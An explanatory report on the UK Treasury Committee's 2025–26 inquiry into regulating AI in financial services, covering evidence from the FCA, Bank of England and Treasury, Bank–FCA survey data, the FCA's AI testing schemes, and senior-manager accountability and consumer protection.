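# What the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury told MPs about regulating AI in finance

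## The inquiry, the witnesses and the state of AI use in finance

In 2025 the United Kingdom had no rules specifically for artificial intelligence (AI) in financial services. A bank that used AI to decide on loans, or an insurer that used it to settle claims, followed the same financial rules as a competitor that used staff instead. Such rules are technology-neutral, though officials mostly called them "technology-agnostic". The Treasury Committee of the House of Commons spent that year asking whether they were good enough. It questioned the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England in October, and the Economic Secretary to the Treasury, the minister responsible for the financial sector, in November. All of them said the existing rules were adequate for now. The Committee disagreed in a January 2026 report that criticised a "wait-and-see" approach, and the FCA, the Bank and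 the Treasury replied in April.

### Who can make rules

A select committee is a group of backbench MPs from several parties who examine the work of a government department and its associated public bodies. The Treasury Committee, chaired by Dame Meg Hillier, covers the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA. It can call witnesses, ask for documents, publish what it learns and recommend changes. By convention, the government responds to its reports in writing. The committee cannot make rules or order a regulator to make them. Its influence comes from publicity and from witnesses expecting to be questioned again.

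The bodies giving evidence to the MPs have the power to make rules. The FCA regulates conduct, meaning how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety and soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms, so a big bank answers to both regulators. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), also part of the Bank, looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, such as many firms selling the same assets at the same time. It can recommend that the regulators act, or direct them to.

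The Treasury prepares financial legislation for Parliament and sets the regulators' priorities through remit letters from the Chancellor. It also decides which technology suppliers to designate as critical third parties, which lets the financial regulators oversee those suppliers' services to the sector. The Economic Secretary told MPs that another department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, would run the consultation the government had announced on general AI legislation, and that she did not know when it would take place. Nobody from that department gave oral evidence.

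### The course of the inquiry

The Committee launched the inquiry on 3 February 2025 and received 84 written submissions. It heard from the industry first, on 7 May (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). The witnesses were Jana Mackintosh of UK Finance, which represents banks, David Otudeko of the Association of British Insurers and Amandeep Luther of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe. Hillier later summed up the industry's message as "Nothing to see here. It's all fine. We will manage this", though she acknowledged that she might be mischaracterising it. On 24 June the Committee heard from three academics (Treasury Committee, 2025): Sandra Wachter of Oxford, who works on technology and regulation; Galina Andreeva of Edinburgh, who studies credit; and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge.

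The MPs also wrote to AI providers. The Treasury Committee's list of publications for the inquiry, *AI in financial services* (2025), has the letters under 17 September and the companies' responses under 9 October. The regulators' session on 15 October had 76 numbered questions. The minister's, on 4 November, had 74, but the first eleven were about her wider brief, mainly savings, share ownership and the coming Budget. Hillier and the minister exchanged letters before and after that hearing, the last dated 13 November.

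The Treasury Committee published its *15th Report* (2026) on 20 January 2026. The Bank wrote to the Committee about its response on 16 March, and on 16 April the Committee published the replies together in its *7th Special Report* (2026). According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA each replied, and the Treasury agreed with the MPs that the safe adoption of AI offered significant opportunities to consumers and the wider economy.

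### The witnesses

Four people testified at the regulators' session on 15 October, recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Two were from the FCA. Jessica Rusu, its Chief Data, Information and Intelligence Officer, answered some questions expressly as a data scientist. David Geale, its Executive Director of Payments and Digital Finance, took most of the questions about day-to-day supervision.

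Tom Mutton spoke for the Bank. He was Director of Central Bank Digital Currency, which concerns a possible digital pound, but he was also familiar with AI in finance, as the Bank and the FCA thanked him and Rusu for their comments on the 2024 survey of AI use that he went on to quote. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, appeared alongside him. External members come from outside the Bank's staff and form their own judgement. Hillier introduced Hall as independent and said that Mutton would be speaking more for the Bank. Hall's answers therefore give the view of one FPC member and do not commit the Bank.

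Lucy Rigby, the Economic Secretary, was the only minister to testify. She appeared on 4 November with the Treasury officials James Fairburn (Deputy Director for Financial Stability Strategy and Analysis) and Catherine McCloskey (Deputy Director for Financial Services Strategy) (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Rigby had once sat on the Committee. She was new to the job, the third person to hold it in just over a year and a half by Hillier's count, and said her core priority was delivering a strategy to make the UK the leading jurisdiction for financial services by 2035.

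She had watched the regulators' session and referred the MPs back to it on several points. When John Grady, one of the MPs, said to her that the Bank and the FCA were monitoring AI for now and would step in if something went wrong, she accepted that description. Her evidence is a good source on government policy but adds less on the facts of AI use, because her account of the risks relied partly on what the Bank had said three weeks earlier.

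### What the witnesses said about AI use, and what firms had reported

Rigby gave the MPs examples of AI use in finance. The insurer Aviva had used it in processing claims and cut complaints by, she thought, 65%. HSBC was running a pilot with Google to detect financial crime. Banks were using automated document analysis to speed up "know your customer" checks, in which a firm verifies who its clients are. These are success stories, several of them taken from reports by consultants and trade bodies, and they don't show how common or important such uses are.

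The witnesses' main source on AI use was the survey that the Bank and the FCA run together. The edition available to them, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), was the third in the series and was eleven months old when the regulators testified. It covered 118 firms: 50 UK banks and other deposit-takers, 19 insurers, 18 international banks and 31 others, including lenders, asset managers, exchanges and payment companies. It found that 75% were using AI, up from 58% in the 2022 survey, and another 10% planned to start within three years. Use was most common among insurers, at 95%. UK banks and other deposit-takers made up more than two-fifths of the sample, so the 75% figure is a poor guide to AI use among, say, small brokers.

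"AI" also included technologies other than chatbots, often older ones. The most common type of model, accounting for 32% of uses, was gradient boosting, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees into one prediction. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots run on, accounted for 17%.

The survey asked firms to rate the "materiality" of each use, meaning how much it mattered. Firms could consider quantities, such as the number of customers a model affected, and less measurable factors, such as its weight in business decisions or its possible effect on the firm's solvency. They rated 62% of their uses low, 22% medium and 16% high.

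Mutton gave the MPs a different number, saying that firms had identified "roughly 70%" of AI workloads as low-impact. He may have been thinking of the survey's 71% figure, which covers foundation models only. The figure for all AI was 62%, so firms rated 38% of uses as medium or high, compared with the 30% his number implies. That difference is modest, and his surrounding remarks were more misleading. He said that with proper regulation and understanding it would be appropriate for AI "to start to be used in more material workloads", but firms already rated about one use in six as highly material. He also gave identity checks and anti-money-laundering work as examples of low-stakes use. Such work normally belongs to a firm's risk and compliance function, which was one of the three areas where the Bank of England found high-materiality uses to be most common, along with general insurance and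 retail banking.

The claim then changed as others repeated it. Later in the same session Rusu told the Treasury Committee that Mutton had "highlighted that 70% of applications are internal, back office". Mutton had made a different claim, because where a firm uses a system does not determine how much the system matters. A model that no customer sees can still determine a bank's estimate of how much capital it needs.

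Three weeks later, Hillier asked Rigby what the government was doing about the danger of wrong information getting into an AI model. Rigby pointed to the PRA's guidance on models and told the Treasury Committee that the risk was "being minimised by virtue of AI being used for lower-materiality decisions". A count of uses is not enough to support that claim, because it treats a tool that sorts emails and a model that prices a million insurance policies as one use each, and it relies on firms' own assessments.

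Mutton's other statistic concerned how well firms understood their own AI. He first said that only 34% of management felt they had a full grasp of the models they were using. That was correct, or nearly so, since 34% of firms using or planning to use AI claimed "complete understanding" of it. Another 46% claimed only "partial understanding". Later in the session he reversed the finding by saying that 34% of firms lacked full understanding. The actual share was at least 46%, and counting every firm that did not claim complete understanding makes it 66%, about twice the figure he gave.

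### The position in late 2026

The Bank and the FCA ran the survey again in the summer of 2026. Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, noted that it was voluntary, stayed open until 31 July and extended to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some freedom to act. The Bank of England published the results on 26 October in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The 2026 figures in the table come from two news accounts of that publication, DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

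| | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196, of which 105 completed the full survey |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Uses in operations and IT | about 22% | about 31% |
| Uses rated highly material | 16% | about 7% |
| Newer kinds of model | foundation models: 17% of uses | generative AI: 56% of systems |
| Understanding | 34% of firms "complete", 46% "partial" | deep knowledge of in-house systems: 77% of respondents; of suppliers' systems: 24% |

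The regulators warned against reading the two columns as a simple trend, because the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed. Firms with the most to report may also be more likely to answer a voluntary survey about AI. Even so, generative AI rose from a minor category to more than half of all systems, which is too large a change for sampling or the slight change of definition to explain. Measured by number of systems, the technology the witnesses discussed in 2025 was mostly of an older kind than what firms were running a year later.

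The fall in highly material uses from 16% to about 7% supports Mutton's argument less than it seems to, because Wraight also reports that the absolute number of such systems was higher than in 2024. The total number of systems reported must therefore have more than doubled (16 divided by 7 is about 2.3). The number of responding firms rose by only two-thirds, so the average respondent reported more systems, and most of the additions were less important. A bank that gives its staff fifty new drafting tools lowers its percentage of highly material systems without making its credit model safer. The percentages also disproportionately reflect a few heavy users, since ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems reported, while almost half of firms had ten or fewer.

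Agents barely featured in the 2024 survey. By 2026, 80% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed them, and a further 14% planned to within a year. DIGIT reports that all of the 80% used agents to support human decisions, while 46% of firms had agents that could execute actions within predefined rules and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain steps. Only 2%, or about two firms out of 105, had agents that could start and carry through actions with little real-time human involvement. Agents handled automated communications with customers at 16% of firms, and 34% expected to use them for this within the year. No more than 9% expected to use agents within the year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. On this evidence, Geale's remark to the MPs in 2025 that firms were stepping into AI "cautiously" still held for the most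 sensitive decisions.

In 2024 the regulators had already attributed firms' incomplete understanding of their AI largely to models bought from outside. The gap between in-house and bought AI was clearer in 2026, when about three-quarters of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they had developed themselves, but only about a quarter reported it of the AI they had bought, which by then made up 39% of all systems. In place of that knowledge, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contract terms. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had a firm-wide AI policy or set of standards, but only around half reported monitoring their systems continuously, and only around half reviewed them periodically.

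## Why the witnesses opposed AI-specific rules, and how the FCA tests AI with firms

The witnesses described the approach they defended as technology-agnostic, principles-based, outcomes-based and flexible. These words cover two separate ideas: technology neutrality, and outcomes-based regulation, which states the result a firm must achieve and leaves the method to the firm. A rule can have one quality without the other. An order to answer every complaint by letter within ten days would be prescriptive, but it would apply to firms whether or not they used AI. A requirement that AI lending models treat similar applicants alike would state only a result, even though it singled out one technology.

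Rigby conflated outcomes-based regulation with technology-agnostic regulation when she told the Treasury Committee that the framework was "principles-based, outcomes-based and flexible, because it is technology-agnostic". The FCA could in principle write a rule about AI that sets an outcome. The witnesses hardly discussed that option, and most of their arguments against AI-specific rules were arguments against detailed ones.

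Hillier asked how a technology-agnostic regulator could show that it understood the extra risks of AI. Rusu replied that regulators should not tell firms which provider or technique to use, and that the FCA meant to be "increasingly tech positive", which did not answer the question. Hall came closer to answering it when he told the Treasury Committee that "technology agnostic is not technology blind". He said the FPC still had to examine, for example through stress tests, whether AI was changing the shocks that firms might face. He added that the stance was not "hard-coded" and that the FPC would consider changing it if something specific to AI called for that.

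The Bank already had guidance that fitted Hall's description. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, pointed the MPs to the Model Risk Management Principles that the Bank issued to banks in 2023. The principles cover all kinds of models, but the Bank deliberately included factors relevant to AI.

### Four claims and the MPs' objections

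The witnesses argued that the rules should stay as they are because AI mostly worsens risks regulators already know, detailed rules quickly go out of date, stable expectations help firms adopt AI safely, and regulators can learn enough from results without inspecting the models.

Geale told the Treasury Committee that in many cases "the risk already exists and AI perhaps exacerbates it". His example was reliance on outside suppliers, which firms had long before AI and which regulators had tools to deal with. Hillier objected that models which learn from themselves could produce results for customers that the firm never intended. John Glen, a former Economic Secretary, worried that the most advanced firms' models might start in an FCA test and then develop beyond what was tested.

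Mutton's evidence partly supported the MPs. He described some models as "very dynamic", and told John Grady that knowing when a model has changed was among the hardest parts of the problem. A traditional credit scorecard changes when the lender changes it, but the supplier of a general-purpose model may alter it after the bank renting it has tested it. Geale was probably right that the types of harm are familiar (unfair refusals, outages, bad advice), but checks designed for more static systems may not catch them.

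On the speed of change, Rusu said that if the FCA had copied other jurisdictions, it might already be rethinking what it had written. A regulator might have listed credit as a high-risk use and decided that no algorithm should be involved in it, she said, but the FCA had since seen "many compelling examples" of customers doing better when lenders used AI. She gave no figures for this and named no jurisdiction. The European Union's AI Act does class the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but this imposes duties on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight rather than banning AI from lending. Rusu's example is therefore a good argument against a ban, but a much weaker one against the kind of rule the EU chose.

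Hillier accepted that Parliament legislates slowly but suggested that legislation might still be needed. Pressed on whether she could foresee any need for limits, Rusu would not rule out that AI might one day require regulation. The slowness of legislation is a reason not to fix details in an Act, but also a reason to start work before harm appears. It matters less for the FCA's rulebook, which the FCA can amend after consulting, without an Act of Parliament.

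Hall argued that outcomes-based rules provide stability, because firms know what regulators expect and know that a new technology has not changed those expectations. He said this was valuable while the technology itself is so uncertain. The Bank later gathered some evidence for this view at three roundtables in late 2025, with UK-focused banks, global banks and insurers. Breeden reported that the industry supported the PRA's framework. Firms are well placed to know whether the existing rules hinder them, but they are not the best judges of whether those rules are strict enough, because they would bear the cost of new ones.

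Firms also need to know what a general expectation means for a particular AI system. Rigby acknowledged to the Treasury Committee that some in the industry wanted more specific guidance on particular uses of AI. Many respondents to a 2022 joint discussion paper from the Bank and the FCA saw no regulatory barrier to adopting AI safely, but respondents also thought that live guidance or examples of best practice could help. In its account of the Committee's January report, the law firm HFW noted a concern that confusion about the framework could itself affect adoption. The FCA eventually chose to provide guidance of this kind rather than make new rules or stay silent.

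### What supervisors can see from outside a model

The claim about results drew the most questions. Geale told the Treasury Committee that he would not expect supervisors to examine an individual model, because "they are not coders". They could look at what a firm had designed a product to do, the controls around it (such as a dedicated AI risk committee) and what customers received. Under the Consumer Duty, firms must test those results and be able to produce the evidence. Supervisors could also follow complaints, ombudsman cases and sales trends.

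Speaking as a data scientist, Rusu defended the method, saying that one tests a model by comparing its inputs with its outputs. Suppose a model learns to predict chief executives' performance from ten cases, nine of them men. An analyst who expects a different balance in future can add artificial records to the training data so that the model does not simply reproduce the imbalance. The example explains more about how a firm might correct a bias it has already noticed than about how a supervisor outside the firm would notice one.

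Hillier then asked whether the FCA would pick up a rogue piece of data. Geale replied, "Genuinely, I do not think that we would". He said supervisors would look for odd results, expect the firm to correct them, and then expect it to trace the cause. Supervision by results can work when harm is frequent and visible, but a customer whom a model wrongly turns down for a loan usually has nothing to compare the decision with, and so may never complain. Even when the method works, some customers have already been harmed by the time anyone finds the problem.

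Much then depends on whether regulators have staff who can ask good questions. Rusu said that every FCA colleague had received AI training and that her own team had doubled in four years. Mutton said that specialists in credit and market risk dominated supervision at the Bank when he started there, but that operational risk and technology now made up a growing share of its skills. He did not think it realistic to train everyone to interrogate a model, but said the Bank needed enough people who could scrutinise a firm's framework and its critical choices about modelling and data. Three weeks later Rigby assured the Treasury Committee that the regulators had the powers and technical understanding they needed, though she relied partly on the regulators' own answers. Nobody told the MPs how many staff could examine a complex model, and general training for all staff does not show how many can.

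The Bank and the FCA also set up the AI Consortium in May 2025 to gather views from industry and other experts. According to Breeden, its members work on four subjects: dependence on a few suppliers, the spread of AI into uses such as credit assessment and trading, the explainability of generative AI, and the possibility that AI could speed up contagion in markets. The Consortium advises the regulators and has no power to inspect firms.

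### The Supercharged Sandbox and AI Live Testing

When Hillier asked how the FCA could go back and examine a model, Rusu cited its two testing schemes. These give the FCA a closer view of firms than ordinary supervision does, but only of those that take part.

The Supercharged Sandbox is for early ideas. According to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page, participants work in a secure cloud environment with access to powerful graphics processors, AI software, mentors and synthetic datasets (artificial records built to resemble real ones). At the end they can present their work to industry and regulators. NayaOne provides the platform, and Nvidia provides the computing infrastructure and software. For the second group, FCA staff also arranged access to Anthropic's Claude models. Synthetic data lets a small company test a fraud detector without using anyone's bank records, but a model that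 performs well on this data still hasn't been tested on real customers.

AI Live Testing is for products closer to being used. It is voluntary and competitive, and A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Second Cohort Of AI Live Testing Applications Now Open* describes it as open to firms that have developed a proof of concept. Participating firms receive tailored support from the FCA and Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, on evaluating a product, managing its risks and monitoring it once it is running.

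Asked for an example in simple English, Rusu described a firm that wanted to turn a typed question-and-answer chatbot into a conversational one. During testing, the firm would need to build guardrails so that the chatbot declined to give advice about a customer's personal situation. Hillier had asked what the FCA does at each stage, but the example was mostly about what the firm does. She then asked whether the FCA would see all of the work and whether firms would have any problem sharing it, and Rusu replied, "No, they shouldn't."

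Rusu told the Treasury Committee that more than 132 firms had applied to the Sandbox and "50-odd more" to AI Live Testing. When Grady asked whether the FCA could keep up, Rusu said it had doubled its throughput. Bobby Dean said financial technology companies had told him that the FCA's sandbox was easier to get into a few years earlier. He argued that firms feel safer entering a market after such a test, so a shortage of places could hold back growth. Rusu said more money would "not necessarily" mean more places. She had kept the acceptance rate at 30%, "pretty flat" over four years, because applications had to be of high quality and promise a real benefit. Other firms could learn from the results that the FCA would publish.

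The Sandbox's acceptance rate has been well below that 30%. The FCA took 22 of the 132 applicants (17%) for the first group, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and 21 of 199 (11%) for the second, which began in July 2026. Rusu may have been referring to the FCA's innovation services as a whole. Applications rose by half between the two groups, but the FCA accepted one fewer. The additional applications may have been poor, or the Sandbox may have a fixed capacity, as Dean suspected.

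AI Live Testing is smaller still. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each. It has named seven members of the first, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. In April 2026 the FCA (2026) announced eight for the second, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Their projects include credit score insights for consumers, payments made by AI agents and money laundering detection. Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, is in both groups and in the second Sandbox group.

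Together the two schemes have offered about 58 places, some of them to technology companies and one to a debt charity, while the FCA regulates around 50,000 firms. The participants are also unrepresentative, because they volunteer and the FCA picks those whose projects look most useful, so a careless firm is unlikely to be among them. Rusu told Grady that testing was an opportunity and not a requirement, and the FCA warns that taking part in the Sandbox does not mean it has approved a product. The schemes are a sensible way for a regulator to learn about a technology, but they do little to close the gap that Geale admitted, because the rogue data he would miss could be at any firm outside them.

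The FCA has begun to share what it learned, as Rusu promised. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice from both schemes and from its supervisory work. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, highlighted the FCA's warning about dependence on suppliers. A month later the FCA (2026) launched an online collection of real cases of AI adoption. The evaluation of AI Live Testing is due in the first quarter of 2027, so there is no published assessment yet of whether the tested products turned out safer.

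### The pressure for growth

Dean assumed in the question that the FCA should help firms grow, and the government wants it to. The FCA has a secondary objective to support growth and competitiveness. Hillier quoted the Prime Minister's ambition "to win the global race" on AI and asked each organisation whether it felt pressure to regulate lightly. Geale said no. Rusu called the FCA's approach balanced. Hall told the Treasury Committee that his mandate had not changed, and that firms could adopt AI quickly in back-office work and more slowly where more was at stake.

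The pressure is easier to see in notes to the FCA's announcements about AI testing, where the FCA says it replied to a letter from the Prime Minister by setting out how it would speed up digital innovation, including by avoiding additional regulations for AI. The FCA thus presented its opposition to new rules as support for the government's innovation agenda, as well as a judgement about risk. Rigby said that the Chancellor's remit letters to the regulators made growth a clear priority and treated the safe adoption of AI as part of it. She also said that adopting AI too slowly was a risk.

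The requests continued after the Committee reported. Mondo Visione's *The Bank Of England And The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's Response* (2026) records that the Chancellor and two other Cabinet ministers wrote to the Bank about AI-driven innovation on 28 January 2026, eight days after the MPs published their criticism. The Bank's replies to the ministers and to the Committee are both dated 1 April. None of this proves that ministers changed a regulator's mind, and the arguments for technology-neutral rules should be judged on their merits. But it is awkward for a regulator to conclude that it needs new rules after telling the Prime Minister it will avoid them.

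### Was it "wait and see"?

The Committee had good grounds from the hearings for its "wait-and-see" charge. Rigby accepted Grady's summary that the regulators would monitor AI and step in if something went wrong. Hall described the FPC's work to the Treasury Committee in much the same way. He called the dangers "hypothetical future worlds" and said the job for now was to watch whether they grew: "Then, we will respond."

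Mutton's evidence is less clear-cut. In his full answer about errors, he started with the checks that come before a failure. He said supervisors already concentrate on firms' frameworks and managers' accountability, much as they check the controls around a trading book rather than every position in it. He also said that a zero-error approach was impossible and that the Bank had to plan for disruption and recovery. He wanted a balance between preventing failures, detecting them and repairing the damage. The Committee's report shortened this answer, and his remarks about errors and recovery could sound like a plan to wait for trouble if read alone. Rusu's statement that the FCA had "enough regulatory bite" comes from a 2025 speech, and she did not repeat it at the hearing.

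*Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reports that all three bodies rejected the label in their April replies. The Bank did so most plainly. "Far from taking a 'wait and see' approach", Breeden wrote, the Bank had "invested heavily" in analysing the risks. Regulation Tomorrow's longer summary attributes an explicit rejection only to the Bank, and reports that the Treasury and the FCA defended the existing rules and described their work.

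Breeden's list of that work includes the 2022 discussion paper, the 2023 principles on models, the Consortium, the roundtables and a decision to make AI a supervisory priority for 2026. The charge of "wait and see" is wrong if it means that AI was unregulated or that officials were idle. The principles on models are the best evidence, since the Bank wrote them with AI in mind almost two years before the inquiry began. Most of the other items, however, are ways of gathering information, which a regulator can do while still waiting to act.

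None of the witnesses told the MPs what finding would justify a new rule, such as a level of AI use in lending or a type of failure. Hall would reconsider if something really new appeared, Rusu would not rule out regulation for ever, and Breeden promised that the Bank "will not hesitate to act when justified". Without a stated threshold, Parliament cannot tell whether the regulators are monitoring patiently or delaying.

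The FCA has since issued guidance on AI. In July 2026 it published a review of AI in retail finance, which Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026) placed in the context of the MPs' criticism. The FCA's October examples of good and poor practice help firms apply the existing framework, as a Latham & Watkins briefing in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) explains. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents in financial services. The FCA now publishes expectations about a particular technology, but the underlying rules remain technology-neutral.

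## Senior managers' responsibility and the duty to consumers

When the witnesses said that existing rules protected customers, they usually meant the senior managers regime, which has covered banks since 2016, and the Consumer Duty. The FCA finalised the Duty in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT was released.

### What the two sets of rules require

Under the senior managers regime, a firm divides its key areas of business among named people and asks the regulator to approve them. The firm sets out what each person is responsible for in a formal Statement of Responsibilities. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance written for the FCA's Board, describes senior managers' central obligation as taking "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their own areas.

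After a failure, the regulator can fine or ban a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business involved, and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Although the regulator formally has to prove all three, in practice a manager with no record of what she checked will struggle to answer the third. Hillier suggested that the accountable person would mainly be the chief executive or the chief risk officer. Geale told the Treasury Committee that it could also be the head of a business unit, but that somebody had to be accountable for deploying the technology.

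The Consumer Duty applies to the firm. Geale explained that a firm designs a product for a target market, decides what outcome those customers should get, tests whether they get it and keeps the evidence. Rigby told the Treasury Committee that this applied however a firm delivered its service, and that the FCA's guidance on the Duty gave algorithms and bias as an example of where firms needed to take care.

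### A wrongly refused loan

Suppose a bank buys a credit model from a supplier and sets it to approve a loan for people earning at least £50,000. An applicant earns £52,000 from two jobs. The model misses the second job when it reads her bank statements, puts her income at £40,000 and turns her down.

Under the Duty, the FCA would start with the target market. If the bank designed the loan for people like the applicant, it should have checked whether they were getting it, for instance by having staff review a sample of refusals. A bank that did this, corrected the fault it found and went back to the people affected would have a good case that it had complied, but one that never checked would not, even if it meant no harm. One mistaken refusal would rarely prove a breach, but several hundred with the same cause might. The applicant still has no right to the loan because, as Geale said, the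 FCA cannot force lenders to lend.

If the bank did break the rules, the regulator could question the head of lending. It would want to know who tested the model before launch, what the supplier had disclosed about it, who would be told if the supplier changed it, and what she did when complaints came in. Galina Andreeva, the Edinburgh credit specialist, told the Treasury Committee that independent teams already challenge the credit models banks develop themselves and test them against simulated shocks. She thought banks could adapt this system to newer AI. That will be harder with models bought from suppliers, which far fewer firms say they understand deeply.

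All this depends on somebody noticing the error. Sandra Wachter of Oxford recommended "counterfactual" explanations, which state what would have changed the decision. She gave the Treasury Committee the example of a customer who is refused on an income of £40,000 and learns that £50,000 would have been enough. With such an explanation, the applicant with two jobs would spot the mistake at once and could complain. Wachter agreed that Google, IBM and others had adopted the method, but she did not know what was stopping other organisations. For Rusu, explaining a credit model meant that the lender should record which variables best predicted the decision and check that the results matched its expectations. That helps the lender understand its model but does not tell the applicant why she was turned down.

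An explanation of one decision is also a poor way to find discrimination. Wachter imagined a model that favours dog owners. Most London landlords ban pets, so Londoners with dogs are more likely to own their homes, and dog ownership becomes an unintended proxy for wealth. Other proxies may track ethnicity. To detect them, lenders have to compare results across groups, but Andreeva said banks had stopped collecting most of the necessary data because they were so afraid of being accused of discrimination. They had age and gender but not the other characteristics that equality law protects. There was also no agreed measure of fairness, and she counted some twenty besides equal acceptance rates. She suggested creating a shared reference sample that lenders could use to test their models.

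Wachter wanted bias tests to be mandatory. She said that two-thirds of the common tests her team had examined did not comply with UK and European law, mostly because their developers had American law in mind. She has a stake in the matter because she created a rival test, though a Dutch campaign group had recently used it to uncover discrimination in student finance. Rusu assured the Treasury Committee that the FCA could see outcomes for vulnerable consumers and other groups. If Andreeva is right that lenders lack the data, that assurance cannot extend to ethnicity or most other protected characteristics.

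### How much a manager has to understand

John Grady asked the regulators about Wachter's view that even the people who build these systems do not fully know what happens inside them. Hall agreed that nobody fully knows. Geale told the Treasury Committee that "I did not understand it" was no defence. Innovate Finance, which represents financial technology companies, argued that the regime requires managers to show that they understood and controlled a risk, which is impossible when nobody can explain the model.

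Geale's full answer was less strict than the phrase suggests. He said a manager should understand what the firm is deploying, "or you should understand what you are seeking to achieve". Under the second option, a head of lending does not need to know how a model weighs ten thousand signals, as long as she knows what results it should produce and can show that it produces them. This fits the legal test, which requires reasonable steps, not complete knowledge. But it again has the weakness of judging a model by its results.

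Hall proposed that the level of understanding required should depend on the risk. It had to be "almost full" for a material risk but could be much less for a small one. He contrasted a research assistant with a trading agent. He also listed ways to control a model that nobody fully understands: setting limits on it, testing it, looking for surprises, comparing it with a simplified version, finding out which features drive its answers and fitting a kill switch.

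This is sensible for minor uses, but it strengthens Innovate Finance's objection for important ones. If a bank must almost fully understand a model to use it for lending decisions, it should not use one that cannot be understood that well. Neither Hall nor Geale said so, but Wachter came closer in June, when she asked whether firms should use systems they do not fully understand in high-risk areas if a more explainable one would deliver the same result.

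Hall's rule also requires firms to rate the risk correctly in advance, and he gave a good reason to doubt that they always can. Before 2008, he said, some institutions did not realise how much their mortgage securities depended on the assumption that borrowers in different parts of the United States would not get into trouble at the same time. An input that hardly matters in normal times can become decisive when conditions change. He suggested using AI itself to search for the conditions in which a model fails.

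### Why the witnesses did not want a senior manager for AI

Grady asked whether the FCA would create a senior management function for AI. Geale doubted that it was needed, because the existing framework covered the responsibility. Rigby gave the Treasury Committee the same answer three weeks later. She said that a high proportion of financial firms had one person responsible for AI, but that managers already answered for outcomes in their own areas. She added that nothing prevented the authorities from creating new categories later.

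Their position keeps responsibility with the person who runs the business, which stops managers from passing the blame to each other. If a bank had a chief AI officer, the head of lending could blame that officer for a bad credit model, and the officer could reply that lending was not his business. The drawback is that the head of lending may know little about AI, while those who do may hold no post that makes them personally answerable.

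Geale believed that personal accountability was making firms cautious. Mills similarly argues that in a race to adopt AI, a firm might treat fines as a cost of doing business, which is harder for an individual to do. The incentive is plausible, though neither offered evidence of its strength. Meanwhile, Rigby told the MPs that the government wanted to cut the burden of the regime by 50%. Much of that cut could come from paperwork, but a regulator needs some of the paperwork, such as Statements of Responsibilities and records of checks, to establish who was responsible for a model.

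### The enforcement record

As evidence that the tools worked, Geale cited a case from before the current wave of AI. He told the Treasury Committee that the FCA had taken enforcement action against a high-cost, short-term lender that did not adequately understand what its algorithm was doing, and that the outcomes were not good enough. He did not name the firm or give a date. The case supports his claim that ignorance is no excuse, at least for the firm.

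Grady then asked whether the FCA had ever told a firm that its management did not understand its AI well enough. Geale knew of no such case, although the FCA did question larger firms about their controls before they went ahead. John Glen asked about enforcement against firms whose decisions were not transparent enough for the Consumer Duty, and Geale was not aware of any that had concluded. The Duty had been in force for a little over two years, and FCA investigations can take longer than that, so the lack of concluded cases does not prove that the FCA is lenient. But the witnesses had no example of the rules working on AI as they said they should.

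Geale argued that enforcement was the wrong measure and gave savings accounts as an example. The FCA had told firms that they were not explaining customers' options clearly enough. Customers who did not need instant access to their money then moved to notice accounts, which require a wait before withdrawal, and the rates savers received followed changes in the base rate more closely. He called the shift significant but could not recall the figures.

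This is a fair example of supervision achieving something without a fine, but the problem was easier than AI lending. Banks advertise their savings rates, so a supervisor, a newspaper or a customer can compare them in minutes, but nobody outside a bank can look up how often its lending model turns down creditworthy people.

### Customers priced out by detailed data

The model in the loan example makes a mistake, but an accurate model raises a harder problem, because firms could use it to identify unprofitable customers and exclude them. Glen asked the regulators about this. Rusu replied that more information generally meant more accurate prices and could help people whom cruder methods had shut out, such as someone with a good job who lives in a high-crime postcode. She accepted that some people might lose access, but concluded that the more a firm knows, the better it will be at offering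 credit or insurance.

Her answer leaves out that better data can move the cost of claims from many policyholders to a few without reducing the total. Suppose an insurer has 100 policyholders, of whom 90 will claim £200 a year on average and 10 will claim £2,000. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it has to charge everyone £380 to cover its claims. If it can, it charges £200 to each person in the first group and £2,000 to each in the second. Every price is then more accurate, but while 90 people save £180 each, the other 10 pay £1,620 more or go without cover.

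Wachter objected to this on principle. She told the Treasury Committee that insurance was a bet on an uncertain future, and that the bet was no longer fair once the insurer knew everything about a customer who knew nothing about the insurer. Insurers might even charge healthy people more on discovering that they could afford it. Mills likewise warns that it may become harder to tell harmless personalisation from prices that extract more money for no extra value. The Duty's fair value requirement applies to such prices, but it is much less useful to someone whose premium is high because their risk is high.

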